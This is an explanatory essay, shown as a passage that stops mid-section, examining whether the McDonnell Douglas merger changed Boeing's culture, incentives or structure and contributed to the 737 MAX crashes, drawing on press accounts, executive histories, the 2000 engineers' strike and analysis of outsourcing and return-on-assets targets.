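# Boeing's engineering culture after the McDonnell Douglas merger

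## The merger, the crashes and the question they raise

The aircraft manufacturer Boeing merged with its American rival McDonnell Douglas on 1 August 1997. In October 2018 and March 2019, two airliners of Boeing's newest model, the 737 MAX, crashed, killing 346 people. Many journalists and former employees have connected the merger with the crashes. In their account, engineers made the final decisions at Boeing before the merger. Managers from McDonnell Douglas, who cared more about costs and the share price, then took control of the company from within, and the crashes followed. A 2022 Netflix documentary, *Downfall: The Case Against Boeing*, brought this account to a wide audience.

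The account claims that Boeing changed, that the merger caused the change, that the change was in what people believed rather than in their targets or reporting lines, and that the change led to the crashes. Some of these claims could be true and others false. To assess them separately, it helps to know first what the two companies were like and what each wanted from the other.

### Two companies in 1996

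Boeing mostly built airliners. Commercial aircraft brought in about 75% of its 1996 revenue and defence and space work 25%, and it had held roughly 60% of the commercial jet market since the 1970s. McDonnell Douglas mostly built military aircraft, which brought in 57% of its revenue. Missiles, space and electronics brought in 16%, and airliners only 24%. These figures come from Boeing and McDonnell Douglas' *Schedule 14A Information* (1997), the joint proxy statement sent to shareholders before the merger vote. Boeing was also much larger and in better financial shape. CNNfn's *Facts about the merger* (1996) lists 145,000 employees at Boeing and 64,600 at McDonnell Douglas, and a 1995 profit of $393 million for Boeing against a loss of $416 million for McDonnell Douglas.

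McDonnell Douglas had trouble in both its commercial and military businesses. Its airliner division, Douglas Aircraft, won only 4% of new firm orders in 1996 and none for its recently launched MD-95. Management estimated that competing as a full manufacturer would take up to $15 billion and decided against the investment. The company also lost the contest to develop the Joint Strike Fighter, a programme of some 3,000 aircraft, and FlightGlobal described that loss as instrumental in its search for a partner. Other defence contractors had bought one another in the early 1990s as Pentagon budgets shrank, while McDonnell Douglas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bleak Future Forced McDonnell Douglas to React*, neither bought nor sold any assets. The Federal Trade Commission, the US antitrust agency, interviewed more than forty airlines and concluded that the company was no longer a meaningful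 competitor in commercial aircraft, which was one of its reasons for allowing the merger.

Boeing and McDonnell Douglas attributed Douglas's weak sales partly to spending on product development "at levels significantly below competition". Critics of the merger later argued that it brought this reluctance to invest into Boeing.

Boeing wanted the merger partly to steady its income. Airliner orders and defence budgets tend to rise and fall at different times, but Boeing's defence business had become too small to offset downturns in the commercial one. Its board also wanted scale in a shrinking defence market and McDonnell Douglas's experience with fighters for the Joint Strike Fighter contest, in which Boeing was still competing. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Acquire Douglas, Creating Aerospace Behemoth* reported that Philip Condit, Boeing's chief executive, hoped to save $1 billion a year.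 The reasons the board gave shareholders did not include adopting McDonnell Douglas's way of managing.

### How the deal came about

The two companies had discussed a full merger as early as December 1994. Those talks ended a year later over price. McDonnell Douglas opened by asking for about 30% above its market value, and Boeing didn't think it should pay a premium of more than 10%. In September 1996 Harry Stonecipher, the chief executive of McDonnell Douglas, asked Condit whether Boeing was still interested. Condit declined in early October because Boeing was busy buying the aerospace and defence business of Rockwell International.

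Two months later he changed his mind. Boeing's managers expected McDonnell Douglas to bid for the defence assets of Hughes Electronics. That purchase would have made McDonnell Douglas more expensive and left any later buyer with businesses that Boeing did not want. On 6 December, the day the Rockwell purchase closed, Condit telephoned Stonecipher. Condit told The Spokesman-Review that the two had known each other for a long time. They settled the main terms in Seattle on 10 December. Both boards approved the agreement on 14 December, and the companies announced it the next day.

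Boeing's directors discussed the difficulty of joining the two corporate cultures before they authorized Condit to negotiate, and McDonnell Douglas's directors noted that the employees had competed against each other for years. Both boards also noted the strain on management from absorbing Rockwell's business, with about 21,000 employees, and from a steep increase in Boeing's airliner production rate. Any comparison of Boeing before and after August 1997 therefore includes the effects of at least three major changes.

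### Terms, seats and shareholdings

Boeing paid in its own stock. Each McDonnell Douglas share became 0.65 of a Boeing share, or 1.3 shares after Boeing's two-for-one stock split in 1997. At Boeing's December 1996 share price, the deal was worth $13.3 billion, the figure most accounts give. The exchange ratio was fixed, so the deal's value moved with Boeing's share price, and on the eve of completion Boeing (1997) put it at $16.3 billion. A day earlier, the European Commission had removed the last large regulatory obstacle by clearing the merger in its *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997). In return, Boeing gave up exclusive supply agreements with three US airlines, agreed to keep separate accounts for the Douglas airliner business, and made some defence patents available to competitors.

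Boeing was legally the buyer. McDonnell Douglas became its wholly owned subsidiary, and the combined company kept the Boeing name. James S. McDonnell III, a son of one of McDonnell Douglas's founders, wanted both names on the new company and cast the deal's only dissenting vote when the McDonnell Douglas board approved it by twelve to one. Former McDonnell Douglas shareholders received about 28% of the combined company, and four former McDonnell Douglas directors took one third of the seats on its board. They were Stonecipher; John F. McDonnell, James's brother and the chairman of McDonnell Douglas; John Biggs, who ran the pension fund TIAA-CREF; and Kenneth Duberstein, a former White House chief of staff. Condit remained chairman and chief executive, and Stonecipher became president and chief operating officer, the second most senior post.

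These are minority positions, but the shareholdings support the idea of a takeover from within more strongly than the number of board seats does. In January 1997 the McDonnell brothers held about 25.7 million McDonnell Douglas shares, or shared control of them through family trusts and a foundation. At the final exchange ratio, that equals about 33 million Boeing shares, or about 3.3% of the merged company. All of Boeing's own directors and executive officers together held 8.9 million. The McDonnells' stake was too small to decide votes by itself, but with that stake and a board seat, the family could expect other directors to listen.

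### Boeing's chief executives since 1996

The popular account sets engineers against accountants, and the backgrounds of Boeing's chief executives fit that picture only in part.

| Chief executive | In post | Training | Employers before Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Condit | April 1996 – December 2003 | Mechanical and aeronautical engineering | None; joined Boeing in 1965 |
| Harry Stonecipher | December 2003 – March 2005 | Physics | General Electric, Sundstrand, McDonnell Douglas |
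| James Bell (interim) | March – June 2005 | Accounting | Rockwell |
| James McNerney | July 2005 – June 2015 | American studies; business | Procter & Gamble, McKinsey, General Electric, 3M |
| Dennis Muilenburg | July 2015 – December 2019 | Aerospace engineering | None; joined Boeing in 1985 |
| Greg Smith (interim) | December 2019 – January 2020 | Finance career | Raytheon, between two periods at Boeing |
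| David Calhoun | January 2020 – August 2024 | Accounting | General Electric, Nielsen, Blackstone |
| Kelly Ortberg | August 2024 – | Mechanical engineering | Texas Instruments, Rockwell Collins |

Of Boeing's six permanent chief executives since the merger, Condit, Muilenburg and Ortberg trained as engineers. Condit negotiated the merger and ran the company for the first six years after it. Muilenburg was in charge when the MAX entered service and at the time of both crashes. Critics blame both men, who had spent their whole careers at Boeing. Stonecipher later said that he had meant to run Boeing as a business rather than as a great engineering firm, but he had a physics degree and had spent much of his career making jet engines.

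Among Boeing's chief executives after the merger, only Stonecipher came from McDonnell Douglas. He left in March 2005, more than six years before Boeing launched the MAX under McNerney in August 2011. If he brought a new culture that affected the MAX, it must have persisted after he left. Three of the chief executives, Stonecipher, McNerney and Calhoun, had worked at General Electric.

### The two crashes

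The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a short-haul airliner that first flew in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft, approved it in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died. On both flights, a sensor on one side of the nose wrongly indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. The false reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that relied on that one sensor and could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Indonesian investigators also found faults in the maintenance of the Lion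 Air jet and in its crew's handling of the emergency, but both accidents involved MCAS. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world grounded all 387 MAX aircraft then in service.

### Culture, structure and incentives

People who write about Boeing often use "culture" for everything that went wrong inside the company. That makes the popular account hard to test, because any bad decision counts as evidence of a bad culture. Three narrower terms are more useful.

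Culture means the beliefs and habits that people in an organization share about what matters and how things are done. When Boeing developed the 777, an airliner that entered service in 1995, the programme's leaders used the slogan "Working Together" and urged staff to raise problems openly and early. An engineer who reported a flaw because colleagues on the 777 normally did so was acting on culture.

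Structure means who reports to whom, who may decide or stop what, and which work the company does itself. In 2005 Boeing sold the plant in Wichita, Kansas, that built fuselages for the 737. The new owners named it Spirit AeroSystems, and in 2024 Boeing agreed to buy it back. In between, a Boeing engineer who wanted something done differently in Wichita had to deal with a supplier under contract, regardless of what people at either company believed about quality.

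Incentives are what people and units are paid, promoted, measured or punished for. Stonecipher came to Boeing with options on 900,000 McDonnell Douglas shares, which the two companies valued at $46.3 million in June 1997. The merger converted them into options on about 1.17 million Boeing shares, so once they had all vested, each $1 rise in Boeing's share price was worth about $1.17 million to him. He may have cared about the share price anyway, but the options gave him a financial reason to.

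The three affect one another. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs may, after some years, come to believe sincerely that good managers cut costs, and may then promote people who agree. By that stage, an observer would find that both the culture and the incentives favor cutting costs, and would have little evidence of which came first.

### The question and four ways to test it

The competing explanations disagree about the order of events. The merger may have brought in new beliefs that changed people's decisions. Or new targets and reporting lines may have changed decisions first, with beliefs adjusting afterwards. Or outside pressure, chiefly from the European manufacturer Airbus and from airlines that wanted cheaper aircraft, may have driven both, in which case Boeing might have ended up in much the same place without buying McDonnell Douglas. A mixture is likely, but how much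 each cause contributed still matters because the remedies differ. A company can rewrite a bonus plan in a few months, but it can't change the habits of 150,000 people that quickly, and it can do little about a competitor.

Four kinds of evidence help to tell the explanations apart.

The simplest evidence about what caused the change is when it began. If managers were already putting cost ahead of engineers' objections before August 1997, the merger did not start the practice, although it may have strengthened it. A change that began soon after Stonecipher arrived would suggest that the culture was imported from McDonnell Douglas. A change that followed a particular pay plan or reorganization, in whatever year, would suggest that incentives or structure were responsible. If the change kept pace with Airbus's gains, that would suggest a cause outside the company.

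The most direct evidence about culture is what employees believed at the time, and surveys of Boeing staff go back to 1996. But surveys record only opinions about causes, which are weaker evidence than direct observations. Recollections given after the crashes are weaker still, because by then people knew the popular account.

The record of Boeing's decisions about the MAX shows in detail what shaped them. If an engineer never thought of objecting to a risky design, that suggests a problem of culture. If the engineer objected and a manager overruled the objection to protect a schedule or a sales promise, incentives look more important. If the objection never reached anyone with the authority to act on it, structure looks more important. If Airbus or any other manufacturer would have made the same choice in Boeing's position, the merger explains little.

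Boeing's reforms from 2019 onward come closest to an experiment. The company changed its reporting lines, executive pay and stated values, and if conduct improved soon after one of these changes but not the others, that would suggest which change mattered. It is a poor experiment, though, because Boeing made many of the changes together and under closer scrutiny than ever from regulators, prosecutors and the press.

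## The view that McDonnell Douglas managers brought a new culture

The best-known explanation of Boeing's decline is that executives from McDonnell Douglas taught a company of aircraft builders that it existed chiefly to earn money for its shareholders. On this view, the change in belief led Boeing to change its targets and reporting lines.

### The writers and former employees behind it

Peter Robison, a Bloomberg reporter, presents this view at book length in *Flying Blind* (2021). In an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, he recalls visiting Boeing's Seattle headquarters in 1998 and finding "a place at war with itself". He blames "hordes of cutthroat managers" who had learned their trade in defence contracting. A federal mediator privately described the merger as "hunter killer assassins" meeting Boy Scouts, and Robison concludes that "the assassins won".

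The journalist Jerry Useem made this case in an Atlantic essay that a blog reposted as *How Boeing Lost It's Bearings* (Useem, 2019). He described the old Boeing as "an association of engineers" whose executives designed wings and held patents, and traced the MAX disaster to the time when Boeing's leadership "decided to divorce itself from the firm's own culture". The New Republic's *Crash Course*, which called the MAX "the world's first self-hijacking plane", also helped spread the merger account.

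This account is some twenty years older than the MAX crashes, though most readers met it only after them. The Seattle Times' *Boeing's Cultural Revolution* (December 1998) reported a joke popular among lower-level managers, that "McDonnell bought Boeing with Boeing's money". Useem (2000), in Fortune's *Boeing VS. Boeing*, found more than one analyst using the term "reverse takeover". Stan Sorscher, a Boeing physicist who negotiated for the engineers' union, told him that "the sense of destiny has dropped precipitously". James Collins, a business author who had held Boeing up as a model, said that it had been great because it was "an engineering-driven company, not a financially driven company". None of these people knew that the MAX would crash, so their testimony deserves more weight than recollections from 2019.

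The account also lost caveats over time. In 2000 Useem wrote that employees believed Boeing was dismantling one of the most successful engineering cultures ever. In 2019 he said much the same in his own voice. In the Fortune article, Boyd Givan, Boeing's former finance chief, denies ever answering requests for basic figures with "Tell them not to worry". The Atlantic essay includes the anecdote but omits the denial. In 2000 Useem also wrote a good deal about the old culture's failings. For example, Boeing had to renumber 464 pages of drawings to change one part on a 737's landing gear.

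### What Stonecipher said he was doing

Stonecipher agreed with his critics in 2004, when he was Boeing's chief executive: "When people say I changed the culture of Boeing, that was the intent." He wanted the company "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". *Boeing's Culture Crash*, a blog essay, cites the Chicago Tribune as the source of the remark.

Useem's Atlantic essay ends the quotation there. *Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010), an extract from a book by academics who studied Boeing's workforce for ten years, gives a fuller version. Stonecipher went on to say that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company "because they want to make money". So he wasn't proposing to give up good engineering, but he did mean to change what people at Boeing thought the company was for, and this explanation depends on that intention.

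His other famous remark is harder to trace. Greenberg and colleagues write that in a 1998 speech he warned employees to "quit behaving like a family" and become more like a team. He gave a widely noticed speech to the Rotary Club of Seattle that year, which West covered for the Seattle Post-Intelligencer in *Boeing Still Struggling To Achieve Global Status*. In her report, Stonecipher calls Boeing arrogant and himself "profitability driven", and says how much it scared him when an engineering manager declared a design closed to all changes. Her report doesn't include the remark or anything else about families or teams.

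That language was in print by 13 December 1998, when The Seattle Times quoted Condit on moving "from a family culture to a team culture". In the same article Stonecipher said the difference was that "you don't stay on a team" if you don't perform. He also recalled an autumn retreat at which the company had presented the idea to its top 75 officers. The speech to staff may therefore have been a talk to senior managers. In 2000 a Boeing spokesman, Peter Conte, gave another origin in Seattle Weekly's *The next generation*. He said the term came from a "cultural audit" two years earlier, which had counted the family element as a liability because a family will "take care of everybody whether they can contribute or not".

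Condit's role complicates the idea of an imported culture. He was a longtime Boeing man, yet he promoted the new slogan as openly as Stonecipher did. Stonecipher may have converted him, or both men may have drawn the same lesson from Boeing's $178 million loss in 1997, its first annual loss in half a century. Condit told Useem that he had wanted a counterweight to his own style, and he made fun of the rumour that somebody was holding him hostage in his office.

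### Who rose and who left

The new executives didn't replace Boeing's longtime executives at once. On 5 August 1998, just after a meeting with angry investors, Condit told senior managers with tears in his eyes that he would never suffer such humiliation again. After he left the room, Stonecipher threatened to replace them. Over the next four months Boeing pushed out half a dozen senior executives, including Ron Woodard, the head of the airliner business. The Seattle Times called it the first such housecleaning in the company's 82 years. The newspaper's *New bottom line is retirement* (2002) reported that Stonecipher had urged replacing the airliner unit's top managers. Givan had already been on his way to early retirement.

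In April 2000, Boeing made Mike Sears, a McDonnell Douglas veteran with no direct experience in finance, its chief financial officer. One union leader called this a further sign of "who in the hell was controlling this company". Former McDonnell Douglas executives now held both the presidency and the top finance job. Sears later went to prison for breaking government procurement law.

Other appointments fit this view less well. Stonecipher's first choice as finance chief was Debby Hopkins, who came from General Motors Europe, not McDonnell Douglas. In the division that would later build the MAX, Woodard's successor was Alan Mulally, another Boeing executive, who had been running the company's own defence and space business.

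### The engineers' strike of 2000

On 9 February 2000, about 17,000 of Boeing's engineers and technicians went on strike for 40 days. Few people had expected this of their union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA). Its only earlier strike, in January 1993, had lasted a day. Two former members, including Condit, went on to run Boeing, according to Rieder (2000) in *SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)*.

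One engineer estimated that Boeing and the union were only about $40 million apart over three years, according to Braham (2000), in *Prideless In Seattle*. Boeing offered no bonus, wanted supervisors to decide engineers' individual raises, and proposed to replace life insurance worth two and a quarter times salary with a flat $32,000. Its first offer had also asked employees to pay part of their health premiums. The union wanted guaranteed raises and a bonus like the 10% that Boeing's machinists had won the previous September. But the union's executive director, Charles Bofferding, told Braham that the key issue was respect, and that since the merger Boeing had had "an obsession with short-term costs".

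In early February, Boeing's head of personnel, Jim Dagnon, gave the engineers a phrase to rally against when he told The Seattle Times that Boeing used to treat engineers as "the center of the universe" and was becoming a company where costs and efficiency mattered as much as good design. Sorscher told KNKX (2013), a Seattle-area radio station, that he took the message to be "you're just a commodity". Dagnon joined Boeing in the year of the merger, but he came from the railways, not McDonnell Douglas.

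The strikers could do real damage because managers couldn't do some of their work. The FAA authorized certain Boeing engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to approve work on its behalf, and a single aircraft might need more than 50 of their signatures. The union said that all but 24 of the 416 representatives in the Seattle area joined the strike. Estimates of the number of aircraft whose delivery was delayed range from more than 15, in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Strikers OK Contract, Return to Work*, to at least 50, in Useem's Fortune article.

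On 19 March more than 70% of those voting approved a three-year contract. It gave engineers guaranteed raises of 3% a year, technicians slightly more, and bonuses of up to $2,500. Boeing dropped its demand on health premiums. The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message* reported that the company also dropped the cut in life insurance. In a statement released two days before the vote (Boeing, 2000), Condit said the company now better understood what employees meant by respect. He promised his own time to a joint task force, which he named "working together" after the old slogan of the 777 programme.

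The strike is good evidence that many engineers believed Boeing had changed, but weaker evidence about the cause. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that engineers had rejected Boeing's second offer by only 51% to 49%, so a slightly better offer might have prevented the strike. An engineer on strike recalled in AVweb's *The Boeing Strike* that he and his colleagues had relaxed when Condit gave the machinists everything they asked for, because engineers usually received a weaker version of the same deal. His account describes a grievance about pay and fairness, which could have arisen without a merger.

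### The move to Chicago

A year later Boeing decided to move its headquarters away from the engineers. The Seattle Times' *Boeing to move headquarters out of Seattle; manufacturing jobs stay* (2001) reported Condit's announcement that it would move to Chicago, Denver or Dallas by August. In May Boeing chose Chicago, where about 500 executives and staff were to work, some 1,700 miles from the nearest airliner assembly plant.

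Condit said that a headquarters close to one main business is "inevitably drawn into day-to-day business operations". A columnist for the Los Angeles Times (2020) found it "beyond comprehension" that he could see distance from those operations as a benefit. The Atlantic essay adds a less official motive, that executives were tired of being told what engineers thought when they met them in Seattle, which was still a smallish city.

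Condit's explanation makes some sense, though. After the mergers of 1996 and 1997, Boeing had military aircraft in St. Louis, space work in Long Beach and airliners in Seattle, and head-office staff based near one business might well have favoured it. Whatever the motive for the move, distance could still change what executives believed. In Chicago they would know the airliner business mainly through reports, where costs are much easier to record than engineers' unease.

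### How a few executives could change what thousands believe

Executives decide who gets promoted, and ambitious employees study those decisions closely, so executives can influence a company's culture even though they can't dictate what people believe. Managers at Boeing in 1998 could see that Woodard had lost his job after a disastrous attempt to double production, and that his successors would have to account for profits, which jet-factory managers had never had to do before. Even managers who disagreed with Stonecipher could see which arguments executives would listen to.

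Employees would have noticed their superiors' attention to the share price. When Boeing's shares closed at $54 one day in 2000, Useem saw 54 white roses in Condit's office. Executives' computers displayed the share price, as did the walls of a leadership centre outside St. Louis where the company trained its managers. McDonnell Douglas had planned the centre before the merger, and Stonecipher had modelled it on General Electric's. One two-week course included a business simulation in which Condit himself often played a Wall Street analyst and harshly criticised the managers' results.

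Some long-serving Boeing people seem to have been sincerely won over. At a retreat in 1999, Hopkins presented the company's market value as a kind of engineering problem, with factors the managers could adjust, and they responded with many questions. The airliner unit's head of sales, Seddik Belyamani, told Useem that "we're not selling airplanes just for the fun of it" and called this the big cultural change. Mulally was so taken with his weekly spreadsheet of costs, inventory and defects that he told his staff "the data will set you free".

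People who disliked the change could leave. In KNKX's *Did the Boeing engineers' strike of 2000 succeed in the long run?*, a manager named Hank Queen described a friend who resigned in tears after 25 years at the company. It is unclear how many others left. Useem wrote that attrition in Seattle was running at double the normal rate, while Conte told Braham that recent attrition was below the usual 4 to 5%. New employees had not known the earlier Boeing and would learn how things were done from the people who had stayed. One manager remembered company leaders repeating that "this isn't your father's company".

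This view is weakest in explaining how the new culture spread from managers to engineers. The strike suggests that by 2000 most engineers had heard the new message and rejected it, so if something did spread to them, it was probably not a belief in profit. Greenberg and colleagues describe "a culture of fear, distrust and silence", in which employees kept what they knew from their managers. It is more plausible that managers came to believe that cost should come first and engineers came to believe that objecting was useless. Together, these beliefs could lead to bad decisions even if no engineer agreed with Stonecipher.

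### Why the culture would have outlasted Stonecipher

Stonecipher resigned in March 2005 over an affair with an employee. Boeing's shares had risen 52% while he was chief executive, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing forces out CEO Stonecipher for affair* (2005). Aviation Week's *With Stonecipher Gone, Boeing's Culture Clash Will Fade* raised the hope that his departure, after Condit's, would end the conflict.

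Useem and Robison think that by then the culture no longer depended on either man, because managers who had risen under the new standard were choosing the next generation by it, and employees who remembered another way of working were retiring or resigning. Their reasoning applies even to Muilenburg, an engineer. Robison writes that he joined as an intern wanting to design the world's best aircraft but rose through a company that "rewarded financial wizardry". The 787, an airliner that Boeing launched in 2003, more than five years after the merger, and built largely through suppliers, gives their view some support. According to Greenberg and colleagues, employees warned early on that Boeing was giving away too much of the work, but the culture silenced them.

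The culture may not have originated at McDonnell Douglas. Stonecipher had led the company for only three years, after 26 years in General Electric's engine business, and McNerney was also a former General Electric executive. Robison himself compares Boeing's methods with General Electric's and sees the same forces across corporate America. If he is right, Boeing might have acquired much the same beliefs by hiring McNerney, even without the merger. The merger would then explain the timing of the change, and perhaps its abruptness, but not its cause.

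### Whether this is structure under another name

A sceptic could accept that all these events happened and still deny that culture explains anything. Replacing Woodard was an appointment. Making factory managers answer for profits was a rule with a penalty attached, and the move to Chicago changed who met whom. Stonecipher's definition of a team, in which people who don't perform must leave, is about incentives. The sceptic would argue that once the appointments, rules and rewards are accounted for, there is nothing left for "culture" to explain.

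The best reply is that the same post can have very different effects, depending on what its holder believes. Boeing's chief financial officer had the same place in the reporting lines before and after 1998. Under Givan, the earlier officer, the company didn't trust even line managers with cost information, while Hopkins wanted every manager to think like an investor. Somebody also had to choose the new rules, and Stonecipher chose them because of what he already believed about the purpose of a company.

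The reply shows that the beliefs of Boeing's leaders mattered, but it doesn't show that employees lower in the company adopted them. Engineers who kept quiet about the 787 may have absorbed a habit of silence. They may also have been responding to an incentive, the fear of losing their jobs at a company that had announced in 1998 that it would cut 48,000 of them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a case in which incentives changed but behavior did not.

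### What the view predicts

If beliefs brought by McDonnell Douglas managers changed Boeing's culture, the company should look clearly different before and after the merger in August 1997. The difference could appear a little later, since most of the changes under Stonecipher date from 1998 or later. But Boeing's production crisis and its first loss in fifty years fall in the same months and could have produced a harder style of management by themselves, which makes the merger's effect more difficult to identify.

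If this view is right, beliefs at Boeing should have changed as well as conduct. The record of the MAX should show managers treating concern for cost and schedule as common sense even when no bonus was at stake, and engineers often not objecting at all.

Finally, recovery should be slow, because new rules don't remove old habits. The years after the strike fit this prediction poorly. Queen asked each employee what would make work more rewarding and built a programme around the answers. Contract talks in 2002, 2005 and 2008 went much more smoothly, and Leon Grunberg, one of the academics who surveyed the workforce, told KNKX that trust and commitment had improved by 2006. Even Stonecipher adapted, and Bofferding said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Boeing boss focuses on discipline, costs* that Stonecipher was "a different person" as chief executive. By early 2013, however, union leaders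 felt that the respect they had won was gone.

The period since the crashes seems to fit this view better. In April 2026, seven years after the second crash and a year after rewriting its stated values, Boeing published *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026). Employees reported a difference in how they worked together, and the company acknowledged "the work still ahead". Boeing has an incentive to advertise progress, so its admission that work remains is more credible than the progress it reports.

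## The view that incentives changed first: financial targets, outsourcing and executive pay

Some critics of Boeing put more weight on how the company measured and paid its managers than on what those managers believed. They argue that managers judged on a few financial ratios will sell factories, outsource work to suppliers and delay new aircraft, whether or not they respect engineers.

According to Catchpole (2020), in *The forces behind Boeing's long descent*, Stonecipher pressed early on for an after-tax profit margin of 7%, which Boeing had not reached since the 1970s. In its annual report for 1998, Boeing put earnings at 2.2% of sales before special charges and share-based plans. Reaching 7% on that year's sales of $56.2 billion would have taken about $3.9 billion in profit, more than three times what Boeing earned.

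A manager can raise a margin by building aircraft more cheaply, which few engineers would object to. Return on net assets, another measure popular at the time, gave managers a reason to get rid of the factories.

### Return on net assets

Return on net assets is profit divided by the value of the assets used to earn it. A unit that earns 100 a year on assets of 1,000 has a return of 10%. If it sells a plant worth 500 that earned 40 a year, and head office takes the proceeds, the unit then earns 60 on assets of 500. Its return rises to 12%, even though its profit falls by 40.

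Selling a plant raises the unit's return on assets whenever the plant's own return is below the unit's average. In the example, the plant returned 8% and the whole unit 10%.

The sale may still be sensible. If shareholders can earn more than 8% on the 500 elsewhere, at similar risk, they gain. If they can earn only 6%, they lose 10 a year. The ratio rises to 12% in both cases, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to sell.

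It also raises the standard for the next decision. Once the average return is 12%, a plant that returns 11% lowers it, although the same plant would have raised the old average. A new airliner looks worse, because the manufacturer pays for tooling and unfinished aircraft years before the first delivery. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years would take the blame for the lower ratio and leave the profits to a successor.

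### A warning from the Douglas side

The best-known attack on return on net assets as a performance measure came from L. J. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer who presented a paper on the effects of excessive outsourcing on manufacturers at a company symposium in St. Louis in February 2001. In *Out-Sourced Profits*, Hart-Smith (2001) accepted that the measure "might be a worthy overall goal" but called it a serious threat to any organization that used it to judge performance. His main point was that a company that outsources work also outsources the profit on it.

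Hart-Smith thought that ordinary cost accounting hid the damage from outsourcing. A company that outsources a part still has to write a detailed specification, pay for transport, send inspectors and engineers to the supplier, and fix parts that don't fit. Accountants can't charge these costs to the outsourced part, because it is no longer an in-house job, so they spread them as overhead across the work that remains. That work then looks expensive, and managers outsource some of it too. He extended this process to the point where only the sales department is left to carry the overhead, and the company outsources sales as well.

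His argument changes the result of the example above if the unit has to spend 15 a year supervising the plant's new owner. Its profit then falls to 45 and its return to 9%, lower than before the sale. The manager who sold the plant may never find out why, because the 15 will appear under other headings in the accounts.

Hart-Smith also calculated how much companies earn when they keep only the most profitable tasks. A company that makes a 5% profit on a quarter of the work on an aircraft earns 1.25% of the aircraft's value, while one that makes 15% on 2% of the work earns 0.3%. The second company earns less than a quarter as much despite its higher margin, and may never be able to pay for a new aircraft.

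He favoured buying engines and avionics from specialists, and parts from any supplier whose machines were more precise and had spare capacity. He told Boeing to work out the minimum production it needed to keep to fund new products and train future designers, and never to outsource merely because wages were lower elsewhere.

Hart-Smith's main example was the DC-10, an airliner that Douglas developed after McDonnell took the company over in 1967. Douglas had built almost all of the earlier DC-8 in its Long Beach plant, but subcontractors built much of the DC-10. By his account, they made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns. He added that when the company later planned a very large airliner, the MD-12, almost all potential suppliers preferred to be subcontractors rather than risk-sharing partners, and he wondered whether they understood the economics better than the manufacturer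 did.

Hart-Smith had joined Douglas in 1968 and came to Boeing through the merger, so he doesn't fit a simple story of Boeing engineers against McDonnell Douglas accountants. He did think Boeing was taking on something from his old company. He told The Seattle Times (*Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work*, 2003) that he was concerned about "seeing too many of the same policies being advocated". But his concern was with policies, which he had watched fail at Douglas and had never come to believe in.

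Employees e-mailed the paper around Boeing, and someone posted it on factory noticeboards in Everett. Chris Mecray, a Deutsche Bank analyst, called it "more of a rant than anything". In a newspaper interview reposted by the blog *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013), Jim Albaugh, who later ran the airliner division, said he had read the paper six or seven years earlier and found it "pretty prescient".

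It is less clear how much Boeing managers' pay depended on return on net assets. According to a newspaper report copied into the forum thread *Boeing outsourcing the 787 cost us between 12-18 billion*, Boeing did less work in-house to raise this ratio. That makes the ratio a company target, but it doesn't show that anyone's bonus depended on it.

### How Boeing outsourced the 787

When The Seattle Times covered the paper in March 2003, Boeing was planning a new airliner called the 7E7, later renamed the 787. Dan Becker, a vice president for manufacturing, expected it to have more "risk-sharing partners", suppliers that pay for part of an aircraft's development and earn the money back as it sells. "We want to dramatically reduce the cost of introducing an airplane," he said. Hank Queen, vice president of engineering, estimated that the programme would need half as many engineers as the 777.

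*Boeing's Behavior in a Liberalized Marketplace* (Mseitif, 2014), a master's thesis, puts the outsourced share of 787 production at 70%. The share was not much lower on Boeing's existing airliners. According to The Seattle Times, suppliers already did about 64% of the work on them by value, and engines made up about half of that. In *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy* (Destefani), a manager from Boeing's defence business gives a similar range, 65 to 70% of the content of a given aircraft.

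The larger change was that suppliers took on more of the design and assembly. Boeing had been used to receiving thousands of separate components. For the 787, fifty partners in eleven countries assembled whole sections and sent them to Everett, where Boeing planned to join them in three days. Suppliers also designed large structures, paid for the tools to make them, and kept those tools on their own books. This arrangement was attractive to Boeing because the company was trying to raise its return on net assets.

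Boeing delivered the first 787 in 2011, three years late, and *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, a peer-reviewed study of the programme, calls it the longest-delayed in the company's history. Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. Mseitif reports that analysts expected development to cost $5.8 billion and that it cost more than $15 billion. Catchpole puts the aircraft $25 billion over budget. Boeing also had to buy a struggling supplier's fuselage factory in South Carolina, much as Hart-Smith had predicted for sole suppliers in trouble. The head of the airliner division later admitted that recovering had cost far more than keeping the key technologies "closer to home" would have.

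The failure is better evidence for Hart-Smith's view of outsourcing than for a theory about ratios, because Boeing had other reasons to outsource. Becker said that 70% of Boeing's products went to customers overseas, and that some of these customers asked for a share of the work as a condition of sale. Mseitif suspects that Boeing also wanted to weaken its unions. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues say that Embraer in Brazil was the first to outsource in this way, followed by Bombardier in Canada and then by Airbus and Boeing, and that the results ranged from great success to severe delay. Boeing's targets may explain why it went so far so quickly, but a company with different targets might well have tried something similar.

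### Why Boeing sold the Wichita plant

Boeing announced in February 2005 that it would sell its Wichita operations to Onex, a Canadian investment company, and completed the sale that June. Onex paid about $900 million in cash and turned the business into Spirit AeroSystems. Stonecipher was chief executive when the sale was announced but resigned before it was completed. Mulally, who had spent his career at Boeing, ran the airliner division throughout.

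*Boeing's Decline Traced to Decades of Catering to Shareholders Above All Others* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) describes the sale as one of several asset disposals meant to please investors, and says Boeing intended it to cut costs. The sale also fitted Becker's statement two years earlier that Boeing intended to be "the large-scale systems integrator" and to protect the skills it needed for that. Under that plan, a fuselage plant would look like a large asset doing work that other companies could do.

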